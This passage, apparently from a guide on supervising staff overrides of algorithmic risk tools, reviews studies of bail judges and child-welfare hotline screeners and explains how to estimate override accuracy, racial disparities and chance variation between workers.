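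They repeated this for a series of cutoffs and joined the results, which gave the tool's estimated misconduct rate at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%. The tool recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the benchmark at that release rate is 13.8%. If a judge also released 84.5% and 16% of them committed misconduct, that judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.2 percentage points. Finally, the researchers estimated how many judges were above and below the benchmark, adjusting for luck because some judges had decided only a hundred or so cases.

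About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The averages are consistent with this estimate. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, so the people they detained were, on average, less risky than the people they released.

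### Good and bad judges had similar override rates

The most important finding for anyone who supervises by override rate is that the better and worse judges differed little in how they used overrides. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who very probably did worse than the tool and the rest. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Yet the two groups overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on the factors the tool considered. Neither experience nor a law degree distinguished the groups. The only background characteristic that did was a career in the police, which made a judge about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group.

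The stronger and weaker judges used their discretion about equally often, but the stronger ones seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to bad news. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the main result well.

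### What the bail estimates assume

The method requires defendants to be assigned to judges effectively at random. Angelova and colleagues checked this and found that, within shifts, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically between judges. Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

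The choice of a straight line also matters. With a more flexible line, the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants was 13.5% instead of 14.7%, but the results about the judges were broadly similar. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

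The assumption that everyone knows the purpose of the decision is the least likely to hold in other settings. The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers tried counting only new arrests, only missed hearings, and misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and the results hardly changed. Hotline staff have no such single aim, and Cheng and colleagues found that they pursue goals unrelated to the outcome the tool predicts. A screener who closes a high-scoring referral because a visit would do the family more harm than good may have judged the risk correctly.

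With that caution, the hotline could use the same approach to estimate its missing figure. Staff investigated 240 of the 300 families that the tool recommended investigating, or 80%, so the line would not have to extend very far. Suppose calls go to whichever screener is free. Suppose also that investigators substantiate 53% of the reports they investigate for screeners who send 70% of these families to investigation, and 47% for screeners who send 90%. Extending the line through those two points to 100% gives a rate of 44%, or 132 substantiated reports among the 300 families. Investigators have already substantiated 120, which leaves 12 among the 60 families that nobody investigated, or 20%.

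But a small error would change the answer. If the line should have ended at 47%, the 300 families would have 141 substantiated reports, 21 of them among the 60. The tool would then have found as many cases as the staff did, with ten fewer investigations. With only 300 cases, the hotline's estimate could easily be off by three points.

### When Allegheny's screeners saw the wrong scores

The fault behind Allegheny's wrong scores let researchers test the overrides in a different way. Some of the tool's live database queries returned zero for families who did have a relevant record. Analysts could later work out the correct scores, so they could check whether staff departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong. They didn't need to know what would have happened to the families whose referrals staff closed.

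De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with similar displayed scores. If staff had simply followed the score, they would have investigated correctly and incorrectly scored referrals at the same rate. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all referrals flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the top risk band, there was no clear difference in investigation rates between referrals whose score was too high and the others.

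Many of the extra investigations seem to have been justified. In the 11-to-15 band, the county later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated.

Staff did not necessarily notice that the scores were wrong, because the errors were not random. In a follow-up paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of an error from the characteristics of the case. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the screen had shown too low a score, after allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. If staff had merely been correcting the score in their heads, the odds should have been about the same. More likely, these families were at higher risk than even their correct scores implied, and staff responded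 to what they heard on the call or read in the records. Being able to use that information is still a good reason to have a person make the decision, even if staff did not notice the errors.

The follow-up also found a hint of automation bias. Families with a mistaken flag seemed more likely to get an investigation than similar families without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such referrals, too few to be confident about either pattern.

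These errors were also unusually easy to catch. Screeners could still see the correct records in the county's database, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. More often, a tool scores a family wrongly even though all the data are correct, which leaves no discrepancy for anyone to find. The Allegheny studies are good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence of how often staff would catch this more common kind of error.

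### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings in which a judge would see a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores people on their age and criminal history, and it recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases someone without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

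They too faced a selectively observed outcome, because nobody knows whether a person given cash bail would have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond either got one or faced cash bail unnecessarily:

Correct signature bonds + unnecessary cash bail = everyone who would have stayed out of trouble

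Because chance determined which hearings came with a recommendation, the total on the right should be about the same in both groups. Suppose the judge correctly gives signature bonds to 600 people per 1,000 without the recommendation and 580 with it. Then 20 more people per 1,000 must have faced unnecessary cash bail with the recommendation. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing who those people were or how many faced unnecessary cash bail in either group.

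The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, so the tool had some influence. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions, in unnecessary cash bail, or in signature bonds followed by a new crime. They describe the analysis as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

A trial like this measures the effect of showing a judge the recommendation. It does not directly measure the effect of overriding it, because nobody in the trial had to follow the tool, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible answers. The range was narrow enough to show that following the tool in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. The judge's unaided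 decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

This result is compatible with the study of 62 judges, where the tool nearly always did better, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so an overly strict threshold could not count against the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, and when the Dane County judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. A tool can rank people well by risk and still have a badly chosen threshold. In that case, lenient overrides may improve decisions even if the staff who make them are worse than the tool at ranking people by risk. The cities, tools and judges also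 differed, so we can't infer much from either result about a hotline in another state.

### People change as they use a tool

The Dane County trial randomised individual cases, so the same judge saw the recommendations in some cases and not in others. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, argue that this design can give the wrong answer if people change with experience. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the problem.

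They separate the effect of a tool into parts. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from using it repeatedly. These add up to the full effect of adopting the tool:

Full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Using the tool can also have a skilling effect, which is the change in how well people decide without it after they have got used to it. The effect is negative if they have lost some skill. At a hotline, this would matter especially for overrides, because staff who stop practising their own judgement may get worse at catching the tool's errors.

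Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and constant use would gradually make staff 10 percentage points more likely to accept its recommendations. They would accept more good advice and more bad advice, but because most of the advice is good, their accuracy would rise by 8 points (10% × 90% − 10% × 10%). In a trial where staff see the recommendation on only half of their cases, they get half the exposure. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial of this kind would capture about 4 of the 8 points and so understate the tool's benefit. If staff instead got tired of the tool and started to ignore it, a trial with less exposure would make the tool look better than it would be in daily use.

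This may not have affected the Dane County results. An earlier analysis of that trial found no sign that seeing the recommendation in one case influenced decisions in later cases, though the test may have been too weak to detect such an influence.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the workers instead. Some would always see the recommendation, some would never see it, some would start seeing it at different times, and others would stop. Comparing people who have just started with people who have used the tool all along shows the effect of habituation, and comparing people who have just stopped with people who never had it shows whether they have gained or lost skill. But the design needs many people. In simulations where staff gradually came to rely on the tool more, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the full effect more accurately than randomising cases did when habits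 changed strongly, and nearly 3,700 when they changed slightly.

### Asking experts to review a sample

Hospitals often take a simpler approach and ask experts whether the doctor was right to override. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 prescribing alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers rated about half of the overrides they examined as appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about prescribing for people with poor kidney function, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference. The review suggests that it should show fewer allergy alerts and find out why doctors were dismissing the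 kidney alerts.

Expert ratings are opinions, so it helps to check them against what happens to patients. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong et al., 2018) covers 2,448 overrides, 82% of which were rated appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the ratings reflect a real difference in risk to patients, though it doesn't prove that the inappropriate overrides caused all of the extra harm.

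Expert review has a great advantage at the hotline because it covers the 60 families nobody investigated. Reviewers can read the notes of a closed referral as easily as those of an investigated one. They can also judge the decision separately from its result. An investigation that finds nothing may still have been the right response to a worrying call, and closing a referral may have been a mistake even if the child came to no harm.

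The sample should include agreements as well as overrides, to catch errors that staff accepted. The hotline could draw 30 referrals at random from each of the four groups in its table, 120 in all. The groups differ greatly in size, so the hotline has to scale up each group's result separately. If reviewers think that staff wrongly closed 3 of the 30 referrals where the tool also advised against investigating, the best estimate is that 63 of the 630 closures in that group were wrong. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 160. Overrides are easier to assess because there are so few that the sample covers about half of them.

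Reviewers make mistakes of their own. If they know that a child was later injured, they will find it hard to see the closure as reasonable, so the file should end at the decision. It should also leave out the score and what staff decided until reviewers have formed their own opinion. Having two people read each file independently shows how much the judgment depends on the reviewer. None of this helps if the reviewers share the staff's blind spots, which is likely when they trained in the same office. Reviewers also see only what somebody wrote down, so a screener who had a good reason for an override but recorded it badly will look worse than one who wrote up a weak reason well.

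### What an ordinary agency can afford

Most of these methods need more cases than a single hotline has. Suppose the hotline hides the tool's recommendation on half of its referrals, and seeing the recommendation raises the number of substantiated reports from 130 to 141 per 1,000 referrals. The hotline would need roughly 15,000 referrals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 1,000 referrals a quarter, the trial would last more than seven years.

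| Method | What it needs | Could the hotline do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new reports on closed referrals | Later referrals linked to the override log, and a wait of several months | Yes |
| Expert review of a sample | Full case notes and two experienced reviewers | Yes |
| Investigating some lenient overrides at random | Legal authority, spare investigators and at least a year of cases | Possibly |
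| Comparing staff at the same investigation rate | Near-random assignment, dozens of staff, many thousands of cases and one agreed goal | Only with other agencies |
| Hiding recommendations at random | Tens of thousands of referrals, unless the effect is large | Only with other agencies |
| Starting and stopping the tool at random for different staff | Hundreds of staff, perhaps thousands | No |
| Studying a scoring fault | A fault, and records of both the displayed and the correct scores | Only by chance |

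Expert review is the best starting point for most agencies. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on each of the 120 files, the review takes 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. The hotline would learn more about its overrides from one such review a year than from four quarterly reports of the override rate.

Investigating a random sample of the lenient overrides would be the most direct way to get the missing figure. The hotline makes about 240 lenient overrides a year. If it investigated 40 of them, chosen at random, and substantiated 8 of the reports, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 35%. That is imprecise, but far better than a range of 0% to 100%. The burden would fall on the families, most of whom would be investigated after an experienced screener had decided that they didn't need to be. The tool recommended these investigations,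 which makes them easier to defend than purely random ones, but an agency should get legal and ethical advice before it tries this.

An agency that can't afford the larger studies can still make them possible later by having its phone system send each call to a random available screener and recording who took it. Researchers could eventually combine its data with those of similar agencies and estimate the missing outcomes, as they did for the bail judges. This method won't work if supervisors pass the difficult calls to their best screeners, as many sensible supervisors would.

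## Do overrides treat some groups of people differently?

A hotline's override rates can look reasonable overall while staff treat one group of families more harshly than another. A manager can check for this by calculating the rates separately for groups defined by characteristics such as race, disability or neighbourhood. However, a crude comparison can make staff seem to favour the group they treat more harshly.

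### Three figures for each group

For each group, the manager needs the recommended rate (the share of referrals that the tool advised investigating), the actual rate (the share that staff investigated) and the override rate in each direction. Suppose 400 of the hotline's 1,000 referrals concern families in group A and 600 concern families in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended rate | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
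| Lenient override rate | 33 of 150 (22%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| Restrictive override rate | 25 of 250 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Actual rate | 142 of 400 (35.5%) | 168 of 600 (28%) |

The gap between the groups is 12.5 percentage points in the recommended rates and 7.5 points in the actual rates, so the disparity starts with the tool and the overrides reduce it. If the recommended rates had been equal and the actual rates had not, the overrides would have created the disparity. If the gap had been wider in the actual rates than in the recommended rates, the tool and the overrides would both have contributed. These rates don't show whether the disparity is unfair, because group A's families may actually be at higher risk.

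A shrinking gap is also weaker evidence of even-handed staff than it looks. The figures fit together like this:

Actual rate = recommended rate × (1 − lenient override rate) + (1 − recommended rate) × restrictive override rate

If staff override both groups at the same rates, it follows that:

Actual gap = recommended gap × (1 − lenient override rate − restrictive override rate)

If staff had chosen which recommendations to override at random, at the hotline's overall rates of 20% and 10%, the gap would still have fallen from 12.5 points to 8.75 (12.5 × 0.7). This is because lenient overrides would have prevented more investigations in the group with more recommendations to investigate, and restrictive overrides would have added more in the other group. Only the other 1.25 points of the reduction came from the difference between the groups' lenient override rates.

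### A comparison that reverses

Splitting the tool's 300 recommendations to investigate by score suggests that staff were readier to give group B families the benefit of the doubt. The overall rates make it look the other way round, because staff closed 22% of the group A referrals that the tool advised investigating and 18% of the group B ones.

| Lenient overrides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
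| Score near the threshold | 30 of 120 (25%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Score well above it | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
| All recommendations to investigate | 33 of 150 (22%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |

Group B has the higher override rate in both bands, yet group A has the higher rate overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because staff close marginal referrals more often than clear ones in both groups, and 80% of group A's recommendations were marginal, compared with 20% of group B's.

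One way to remove the effect of case mix is to calculate each group's override rate as if both groups had the same mix of scores. Half of the 300 recommendations were near the threshold and half were well above it. With that mix, group A's rate would be 17.5% (the average of 25% and 10%) and group B's would be 22.5% (the average of 30% and 15%).

Both comparisons are correct. The overall rates show what share of the families the tool recommended investigating avoided an investigation, so they describe what happened to each group. The rates within bands show whether staff treated families with similar scores alike, so they are more relevant when staff are suspected of bias. A manager who saw only the overall rates might tell staff to be stricter with group A, although staff were already stricter with group A in every risk band.

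### When the same score means different things

Adjusting for the score makes sense only if a given score indicates the same level of danger in both groups. Suppose neighbours and teachers are quicker to report group A families than group B families for the same conduct, and each report raises a family's later scores. A score of 18 then indicates less danger in group A than in group B.

Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 90 of the 300 recommendations to investigate are wrong. This time 60 of the errors are in group A and 30 are in group B, and in each band the tool is wrong for 40% of group A's referrals and 20% of group B's. Staff who corrected every error and made none of their own would close 40% of group A's referrals and 20% of group B's. A score-adjusted report would show them favouring group A by 20 points. If their manager then told them to treat equal scores equally, they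 would have to reintroduce the tool's bias.

Adjusting for the score can also hide how badly a group has fared. The hotline's staff closed 33 of group A's referrals when 60 should have been closed, and 27 of group B's when 30 should have been. The score-adjusted gap of 5 points greatly understates that difference.

For the same reason, equal override rates do not prove that staff are fair. If staff had made 30 lenient overrides in each group, all of them correct, both groups would have had a rate of 20%. Staff would have corrected every unnecessary recommendation to investigate a group B family, but 30 group A families would still have faced a needless investigation. Rates could also be equal if staff overrode recommendations carefully in one group and at random in the other.

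Managers can look for bias in the score by checking whether families with the same score have similar outcomes across groups, though the outcomes may share the bias. One Allegheny screener told Cheng and colleagues that the agency's involvement inevitably raises the risk of a child's removal, because only the agency can remove children. If staff watch one group more closely, they may therefore help make the tool's predictions about that group come true.

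The same caution applies to adjusting for anything else that staff can influence. If screeners rate group A's homes as more dangerous than similar homes in group B, a comparison of families with the same rating will hide the bias in the ratings.

Ideally, researchers would compare people who pose the same actual risk, whatever their scores. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull came close to this for bail in New York City. Like Angelova and colleagues, they relied on the near-random assignment of judges, but used it to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk. An ordinary hotline has too few cases for this method, but the expert reviews described earlier can serve a similar purpose if the hotline also hides the family's group from reviewers.

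### Allegheny's screeners compared with the tool alone

Cheng and colleagues compared decisions that staff at Allegheny's hotline made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The tool's gap was unusually large at a threshold of 15, but it was larger than staff's at every threshold from 10 to 20.

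To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff mostly considered whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted events over the following two years. One screener wanted to close a referral with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would have achieved nothing. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool gave too high a score to families with a long history with public services, which was more common among Black families in the county. Five screeners said they made allowance for racial bias in who gets reported. Others did not aim to correct for bias, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

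These explanations are plausible, although staff gave them at least three years after the decisions. They also make accuracy harder to judge. If being right means investigating exactly those children who later had a new referral within two months or left home within two years, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time and staff were right 46.5% of the time. But staff were not trying to predict either event.

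The smaller gap might suggest that staff overrode the tool more favourably for Black children. The counts that Cheng and colleagues published imply the reverse:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient override rate | 31% | 35% |
| Restrictive override rate | 45% | 40% |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% as the share of all white children whom staff investigated against the tool's advice, but its counts imply 19.5%, which is the figure used here.)

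Staff were less likely to override a recommendation to investigate when the child was Black, and more likely to override a recommendation not to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children still shrank, from 20 points under the recommendations to 9 points after overrides, because staff overrode so often. Across both groups, they overrode about 33% of recommendations to investigate and 42% of recommendations not to. If they had applied those rates equally to Black and white children, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points (20 × (1 − 0.33 − 0.42)).

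This does not prove that staff were biased against Black children, because the case mix also differed. Among children scoring below 15, 31% of the Black children and 47% of the white children scored below 10. Among those scoring 15 or more, 52% of the Black children and 44% of the white children had a flag for mandatory investigation. Black children's scores were therefore higher on both sides of the threshold, which would make overrides look harsher for them even if staff treated equal scores equally. Some of the overrides were also not real disagreements. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores for the period when the software displayed wrong ones, and they counted scores of 10 to 14 as advice not to investigate.

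Following the tool automatically would have produced a much larger racial gap than staff decisions did, and this is the finding that matters most to families. But random overrides would also have narrowed the gap, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence of how fairly staff used their discretion.

### Allegheny before and after the tool

In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) examined nearly 80,000 referrals from 2010 to September 2019, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children but no Black children. The researchers compared how each group's investigation rate changed after that date, and estimated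 that the tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, or 31%.

They then compared referrals with the same score, calculating scores for the years before the tool existed and adjusting for the type of allegation, the children's ages and other details. The gap had been 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points, or 48%. In an earlier draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) explained that such a gap can be read as unwarranted only if the score predicts equally well for both races. The later version tries to avoid relying on the score by comparing referrals with the same potential for future maltreatment, using a child's entry into foster care within six months as a proxy. On that measure, the gap fell from about 9–10 points to about 6–7.

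The racial gap fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65%. Most of these referrals trigger the default to investigate. Staff investigated more high-scoring referrals after the tool arrived, and the increase was larger for white families. The racial gap can therefore narrow because staff investigate more white families, rather than fewer Black families.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports a larger reduction for the highest-risk referrals, from 10.6 points to 1.8, but notes that the size and precision of the reduction varied. The county has an interest in showing that its tool works, as do two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool and disclose that they still work with the county.

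The before-and-after method also assumes that nothing else changed the gap at about the same time. Cheng and colleagues doubt this, because the county changed other policies and practices in those years. The overall gap seems to have grown again after its initial fall, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. That pattern fits the explanation that the default caused most of the reduction.

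Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. The objection is fair if the question is whether to introduce a tool, but it is weaker for someone supervising overrides, because every override statistic compares what staff did with what the tool advised.

The two results are compatible because a tool whose recommendations have a large racial gap can reduce the gap in final decisions if staff follow it where they used to be inconsistent and override it elsewhere. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the gap was 11 points before the tool was introduced and 9 when staff used it. It would have been 20 with the tool alone.

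### Harsher overrides in Kentucky

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a change to bail in Kentucky that produced a different result. The state scored defendants from 0 to 24 and told judges whether each was low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14 or more), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so the only possible override was a restrictive one, requiring money bail from a low- or moderate-risk defendant.

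Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges, because some of the blame for a release that went wrong would now fall on the policy's designers.

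In a July 2023 draft of the same study, Albright broke down the effect by race. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference persisted among Black and white defendants with identical scores, whom judges had treated similarly before the law took effect. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a 3.3-point gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

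| Gap in percentage points, to the disadvantage of Black people | Before the tool or recommendation | If staff had always followed it | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny: investigation | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Kentucky: money bail | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The Kentucky result is stronger evidence of unequal overriding than a gap in outcomes alone would be. The 3-point gap would have shrunk if judges had overridden the recommendation at the same rate for both races, but it almost tripled.

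However, most of the difference was between judges rather than within each judge's decisions. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, so Black defendants were concentrated in front of the judges who followed the recommendation least often.

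This is a case-mix effect like the one at the hotline, with judges in place of score bands. But adjusting for the judge here would hide a real disparity, because a Black defendant was more likely to face money bail than a white defendant with the same score elsewhere in the state, even if the local judge treated everyone alike. Comparing defendants who faced the same judge is still useful for choosing a remedy. Training judges to treat Black and white defendants equally would probably achieve less than finding out why judges in certain counties ignored the recommendation.

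### Comparing individual cases

Override rates can show a difference between groups, but someone has to read the files to find out whether staff applied different standards. The OCC's withdrawn 1997 bulletin described a way to do this. If a bank decides by score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so different results do not amount to what US law calls disparate treatment. Once lenders can override the score, an applicant may lose out because a lender made an exception for someone else.

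The bulletin told examiners to look for such exceptions in two ways. They could start with comparison-group applicants whom the bank had approved through an override, and find protected-group applicants with similar scores whom it had declined. Or they could start with protected-group applicants whom the bank had declined through an override, and find comparison-group applicants with similar scores whom it had approved. Either way, they then judged whether the declined applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

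Suppose a bank's cutoff score is 200, and a loan officer approves a man who scored 192 because he keeps large deposits at the bank. If the bank declined a woman with similar deposits who scored 193, it would need to justify the difference. A report on overrides could miss this, because the man's approval might look reasonable and the woman's denial, which followed the recommendation, would not appear. A matched comparison of similar applicants catches the problem because it includes decisions that agreed with the score.

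The hotline could use the same method on its marginal referrals. Staff closed nine group B referrals near the threshold and investigated 90 group A referrals in the same band. Reviewers could match each of the nine with two or three of the 90 that had similar scores, allegations and children's ages. If staff accepted a newly arrived aunt as a reason to close group B referrals but investigated group A families in the same situation, the manager would have evidence of a double standard. Reviewers should also compare the 30 group A referrals that staff closed with similar group B referrals that staff investigated.

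The manager should set the matching rules before anyone reads the files, because a reviewer who searches freely through enough files will eventually find a troubling pair, even if staff have been fair. Matching by score also carries over any bias in the score, and a case note may leave out the fact that explains why two decisions differed. A suspicious pair is therefore a reason to ask the worker what happened, and several pairs with the same pattern are much stronger evidence than one.

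### Small groups, missing records and overlapping groups

The hotline's 9 overrides out of 30 give a rate of 30%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. After adjusting for the score, group B's lenient override rate was 5 percentage points higher than group A's, with a plausible range from 6 points lower to 16 points higher. The reversal in the table is calculated correctly, but one quarter of data is too little to tell whether staff tend to treat the groups differently. If the true difference were 5 points, the hotline would need about ten quarters of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

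Missing records can be more misleading than small numbers because the decision may affect what gets recorded. Investigators who visit a family can fill in details that the caller left out, but nobody does this when staff close the referral. Suppose the hotline knows the group of every family it investigated, but not of 11 of the 33 group A families whose referrals it closed against the tool's advice. Group A's lenient override rate would then appear to be 22 out of 139, or 16%, which is below group B's 18%, when it is actually 22%. The hotline should use only the details it had when staff made the decision, and show families of unknown group in a separate row. If that row is large, it may have to drop the comparison. Albright did not compare ethnic groups in Kentucky, partly because 26% of the records did not state ethnicity.

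Studies also define racial groups differently. Cheng and colleagues counted individual children, and treated a child as Black if "Black" was any of the child's recorded races. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals, and treated a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child. A household with one Black child and one white half-sibling counts as one Black child and one white child in the first study, and as one Black referral in the second. Neither method is wrong, but a manager who compares the hotline with published figures should check which one the researchers used.

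Finally, comparing one characteristic at a time can hide unequal treatment of people who share two. The hotline's restrictive override rate is 10% in group A and 10% in group B. Suppose it is also 10% for single-parent families and 10% for two-parent families. The rates for the four combinations could still be very different:

| Restrictive overrides | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
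| Single-parent families | 20 of 125 (16%) | 15 of 225 (7%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| Two-parent families | 5 of 125 (4%) | 30 of 225 (13%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| All families | 25 of 250 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

In group A, staff were four times as likely to override the tool and investigate when a family had one parent as when it had two, but neither of the usual comparisons would show this. The hotline has too few overrides to check every combination, however. Dividing all 130 by direction, group, family type and two score bands gives 16 cells with an average of eight each, and some will look alarming by chance. The hotline would do better to choose a few combinations in advance, guided by complaints and case reviews, and follow them over several quarters.

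## Are differences between teams and workers real?

Suppose the hotline has 25 screeners, who each handle 40 referrals a quarter. Four teams have six screeners each, and the remaining screener covers for all four. Each team handles 250 referrals a quarter. Staff overrode 13% of recommendations overall, but one screener overrode 10 of 40 (25%) and another overrode only 1 (2.5%).

A gap in override rates between teams or workers could come from chance, case mix, local policy, experience or individual judgement. Managers usually want to know about judgement, but the log doesn't record it. At best, they can infer it from the difference that remains after allowing for the other four.

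### How far chance spreads the figures

Imagine that all 25 screeners are identical, and that each has a 13% chance of overriding any recommendation. They would make 5.2 overrides each on average, but some would make two and others nine. The standard error measures this spread:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the underlying override rate and n is the number of recommendations. For a screener with 40 cases, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the average, so a screener's rate could be from about 3% to 23% by chance. For a team with 250 cases, the range is about 9% to 17%. Halving the range takes four times as many cases.

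Chance affects a screener's rate even when the hotline has counted every referral. A manager who looks at the rate wants to know how that screener tends to decide, and 40 referrals are a small sample of the ones that might have come in. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) likewise treated each year's students as a sample when analyzing exam results, because they wanted to draw conclusions about a school's effect on future students.

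Both screeners in the example are just outside the range, but the manager picked them out from 25. Even if all the screeners were identical, about one in 20 would fall outside the 95% limits. There would be about a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm at the hotline in any quarter, and about five false alarms a year on average. Because of this problem, known as multiple comparisons, a rate of 25% would be surprising in a screener the manager had chosen in advance, but not in the most extreme of 25 screeners.

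HealthGrades, an American hospital-rating company, gave one star or five stars to hospitals outside a 90% range, so chance alone would put 5% of hospitals at each end. It reported 10–15% at each end. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* that between a third and a half of the hospitals HealthGrades singled out were probably false positives.

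### Funnel plots

A ranked list of screeners draws attention to the top and bottom, which is where people with few cases tend to land by chance. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended a different kind of chart. Each team or worker is a dot, with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average, and curved limits on either side of it get closer together as the number of cases grows:

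Limits = average ± k × standard error

With k = 2 the limits contain about 95% of identical workers, and with k = 3 about 99.8%. HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance for comparing healthcare providers in England, treats a result beyond the inner limits as an "alert" and one beyond the outer limits as an "alarm". The first response to either is to check the data. The guidance covers hospitals, general practices and clinical networks, but not individual practitioners.

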